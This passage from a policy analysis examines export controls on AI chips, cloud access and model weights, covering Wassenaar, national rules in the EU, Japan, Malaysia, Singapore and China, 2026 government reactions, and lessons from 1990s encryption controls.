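The larger problem is that the summary of the rule does not define tolerance. The term could cover a government that knows about smuggling and ignores it, one that has no law against it, or one that asked Washington for evidence and received none. Malaysia and Singapore both say they need more information. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government had seen no evidence of data center tenants reexporting chips in breach of US rules and wanted the shipping manifests first, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US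 AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

Commerce should not punish a government for failing to act on evidence that the United States withheld, even though American investigators may have good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting an informant or a pending indictment. It could judge governments by a short, published test, such as whether a country has a law against diversion, admits inspectors and answers a documented request within a set time.

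### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international agreement on dual-use exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 member states. Members maintain shared lists of weapons and of civilian items with military uses, from machine tools to encryption. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, so Wassenaar coordinates what governments control but cannot stop a shipment. China, Singapore and Malaysia are not members, though Singapore and Malaysia base their own lists largely on the international ones.

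Wassenaar's general test for fast computers is poorly suited to AI. It sets a threshold of 70 trillion weighted operations per second for "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Weapons designers and weather forecasters need such calculations, but AI mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia has given some of its newest chips very little 64-bit capacity. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips is among the most powerful AI machines on sale, yet it performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even at the highest weighting, 0.9, that comes to about 9 trillion, far below the threshold.

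The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could adopt a measure like total processing performance (TPP), but all of them, including Russia, would have to agree. Consensus was slow even before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The members agreed to control intrusion software in 2013, but security researchers objected that the wording would cover ordinary defensive work, and the American version did not take effect until March 2022. The advantage of consensus is that a control adopted by 42 countries leaves a buyer few other suppliers. But it is better suited to technologies that change more slowly than AI chips, which go through a new generation every year or two.

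Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement now get around Russia's blocking of new controls by adopting the same controls separately. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added quantum computers and some chipmaking technology to its control list, but let exporters send those items without a US license to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, and the exception rewards governments that cooperate.

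### National rules on chips, cloud services and models

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 sets one control list for all 27 members, while national authorities issue the licenses. The list traditionally followed Wassenaar, but an update that took effect in November 2025 added items on which Wassenaar members had not reached consensus, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. Governments can also require a license for an unlisted item if it may have a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and can adopt national controls for public security reasons.

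The Netherlands used that last power for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, has needed export licenses for its more advanced immersion machines since September 2023. A year later, the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models, and ASML began applying to it for those licenses instead of to the US government. Japan introduced licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither country named China in its rules, although China was plainly the main concern.

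| Jurisdiction | Chips | Cloud services | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Licenses for listed items, including some advanced chips | No counterpart to § 744.24 | Weights not separately listed |
| Netherlands | EU rules, plus national licenses for chipmaking machines | As in the EU | As in the EU |
| Japan | Licenses for listed items and 23 types of chipmaking equipment | No counterpart to § 744.24 | Weights not separately listed |
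| Malaysia | Permit to send US-origin AI chips abroad | Considering a law to monitor data centers | No specific control |
| Singapore | Licenses for items on its strategic goods list | No separate limit; will facilitate US checks | No specific control |
| China | Controls on materials that chipmakers need | No counterpart to § 744.24 | Licenses for exports of some AI technology, including recommendation algorithms |

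Dutch and Japanese controls help keep China from making its own advanced chips, so they support the American chip rules without duplicating them. They do not restrict a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in Amsterdam or Osaka. The only limit on such rentals is § 744.24, an American rule that Dutch and Japanese prosecutors have no duty to enforce.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export or transship advanced AI chips of US origin. Johari is also considering a law that would let the government monitor how data centers use such chips. Applicants would have to name the operator, the location and the number of processors they planned to bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

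Such a register would be more useful to BIS than another American form, because Malaysian officials can enter the buildings. But it would not make renting to Chinese customers illegal in Malaysia. When asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Johari said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers. A week later, AsiaOne reported that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, so the government may have found a legal basis or changed its mind.

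Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. Singapore can prosecute a false customs declaration under its own law, even if the purpose was to avoid an American rule. It can also let American officials carry out checks. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that it did so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed.

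Many of the chips bought through Singapore never enter the country. Tham, citing figures from 2025, reports that Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. A Singaporean company can buy chips, pay for them in Singapore and have them delivered straight to Paris, so they never pass through Singaporean customs. That sale would not need a license under the five-country requirement, because the American destination test depends on where the chips are sent.

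### Double licensing

Suppose the data center in Johor wants to move 200 of its H200s to Thailand. Malaysian law requires a permit because the chips are of US origin. The EAR require a separate license from BIS because Thailand is also on the list of five. Each government can refuse, and neither has to accept the other's findings. If the owner were American, BIS would require reports instead of a license, but the owner would still need the Malaysian permit.

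Separate reviews by Malaysia and BIS are worthwhile only if they check different things, rather than the same invoice. Malaysian officials can check that the serial numbers on the crates match the ones that arrived, while BIS is better placed to recognize a Chinese front company in Bangkok. The two governments could agree on one set of documents and a common deadline. BIS could eventually waive its license requirement for countries that adopt an equivalent control, as it already does for quantum computers.

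### Chinese laws against compliance

Conflicting laws are a harder problem for a company than needing two licenses, because it cannot obey both laws. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory restrictions that a foreign country imposes on Chinese citizens and companies. A Chinese company harmed in this way can sue in a Chinese court. Under separate rules it issued in January 2021, China's commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with specified foreign laws, though a company can ask for an exemption.

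The commerce ministry linked the 2021 law to AI chips in May 2025, when it warned that anyone who enforced or helped enforce the American guidance on Huawei might be breaking that law. If a cloud company with data centers in Johor and Shanghai installs Ascend chips, BIS may treat it as a violator. But if the company announces that it is rejecting the chips because of BIS's guidance, Huawei could sue in China. Section 744.24 creates a similar problem when a provider ends a Chinese tenant's contract.

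The risk depends on what the company owns in China. A provider can mostly ignore a Chinese judgment unless it has assets there, such as a factory in Suzhou. The wording also leaves room for a company to argue that it is complying with a lawful license requirement and not joining in discrimination, though few would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

A provider can reduce the risk by setting limits that do not depend on nationality. It could cap every outside tenant at 700 H100s unless the tenant passes an ownership review. A French tenant would face the same cap as a Chinese one, so discrimination would be harder to claim. The provider would still have to count its Chinese-owned tenants together, and might have to turn one away if their total approached 12 million TPP.

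China has also borrowed the American method of controlling foreign-made products. In October 2025 it announced controls on those containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and some chipmaking equipment. The following month, after talks with the United States, it suspended the controls for a year. A chip factory in Taiwan or Texas could one day need permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale. American officials who defend the foreign direct product rule will have trouble arguing that the Chinese version is illegitimate in principle.

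### Reactions in 2026

The June letters to Anthropic made no exception for allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey in Britain, write that businesses and government users in those countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best AI is becoming part of national cyber defense and that Washington has shown it can withdraw that access in days, "without regard to alliances". Their argument is not British policy.

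Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbors. They do not think most states can train leading models of their own, since the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run them. Guarantees would be the cheapest measure but also the weakest, because an administration that believed a model was dangerous might break them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that relied on them could come under American pressure.

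Within a day of the November rule, Singapore's trade and digital ministries formally responded that they were studying it and talking to affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said Singapore wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access". She met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS on November 17, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements. Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on goods passing through and was more concerned about chips that local companies use.

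Malaysia had more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Johari told operators to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had clarified them. He also argued that the rule would give investors clear direction.

According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips American companies produce in the country go only to the United States. He said it would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets. His statement was about chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule mainly restricts chips going into Malaysian data centers and who may use them there. The statement therefore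 does not settle whether Malaysia would help BIS act against a Johor data center with too many Chinese tenants.

China objected on behalf of its companies. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but did not say what they would be.

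### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control a technology that businesses everywhere wanted. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could readily export mass-market software only if it used weak keys, typically 40 bits long. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of the leading web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners.

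A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of Netscape's export keys in eight days with borrowed machines. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break. From the end of 1996 the government let companies export products of that strength if they committed to building in "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery gives the authorities a way to obtain the key. In July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

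Foreign companies were selling encryption products that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, published its source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully carry abroad and scan. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the restrictions on publishing source code violated free speech, but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government gave up most of its controls on encryption exports.

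Weak keys remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick ordinary browsers into using it. The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and intelligence agencies may have learned a great deal in the meantime, but outsiders cannot measure that benefit.

This history is a poor guide to chips, because an H200 can't be distributed in a book, and only a handful of factories could make one even with the full design. Export controls on fast computers are a closer precedent, since they also covered physical goods and sorted countries into tiers. In 1996, a civilian buyer in a middle-tier country such as China could get a computer rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license. By 2002, the limit had risen to 190,000 million because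 ordinary computers kept overtaking it. The lesson for chips is that thresholds go out of date, not that controls are futile.

Open-weight models resemble encryption much more closely, because they too are easy to copy and available from foreign developers. If the government banned their publication, courts might treat weights differently from source code, because people can read source code but not weights. Even if the government won that argument, easy copying and foreign supply would still limit the ban's effect.

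The encryption precedent applies only partly to closed weights. Model developers want to keep their weights secret, whereas the inventors of encryption methods had good reason to publish them, because good encryption stays secure even when everyone knows the method. A competent programmer could also write an encryption program at home, while a competitor needs thousands of chips to produce a comparable model. A control on closed weights is therefore more likely to work than the encryption controls were, until someone steals the weights or publishes an equivalent model.

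Access to a hosted model differs most from the encryption precedent. The US government could not disable copies of PGP that were already abroad, but it got Fable switched off everywhere within hours. Foreign customers may still respond as they did to the encryption controls. Thawte, a South African company, built part of its early business on selling a secure web server with full-strength encryption to customers outside the United States, and in 1999 the American company VeriSign bought it for about $575 million. A foreign hospital that lost Fable in June would have similar reasons to look for a supplier that the US government could not order to stop service.
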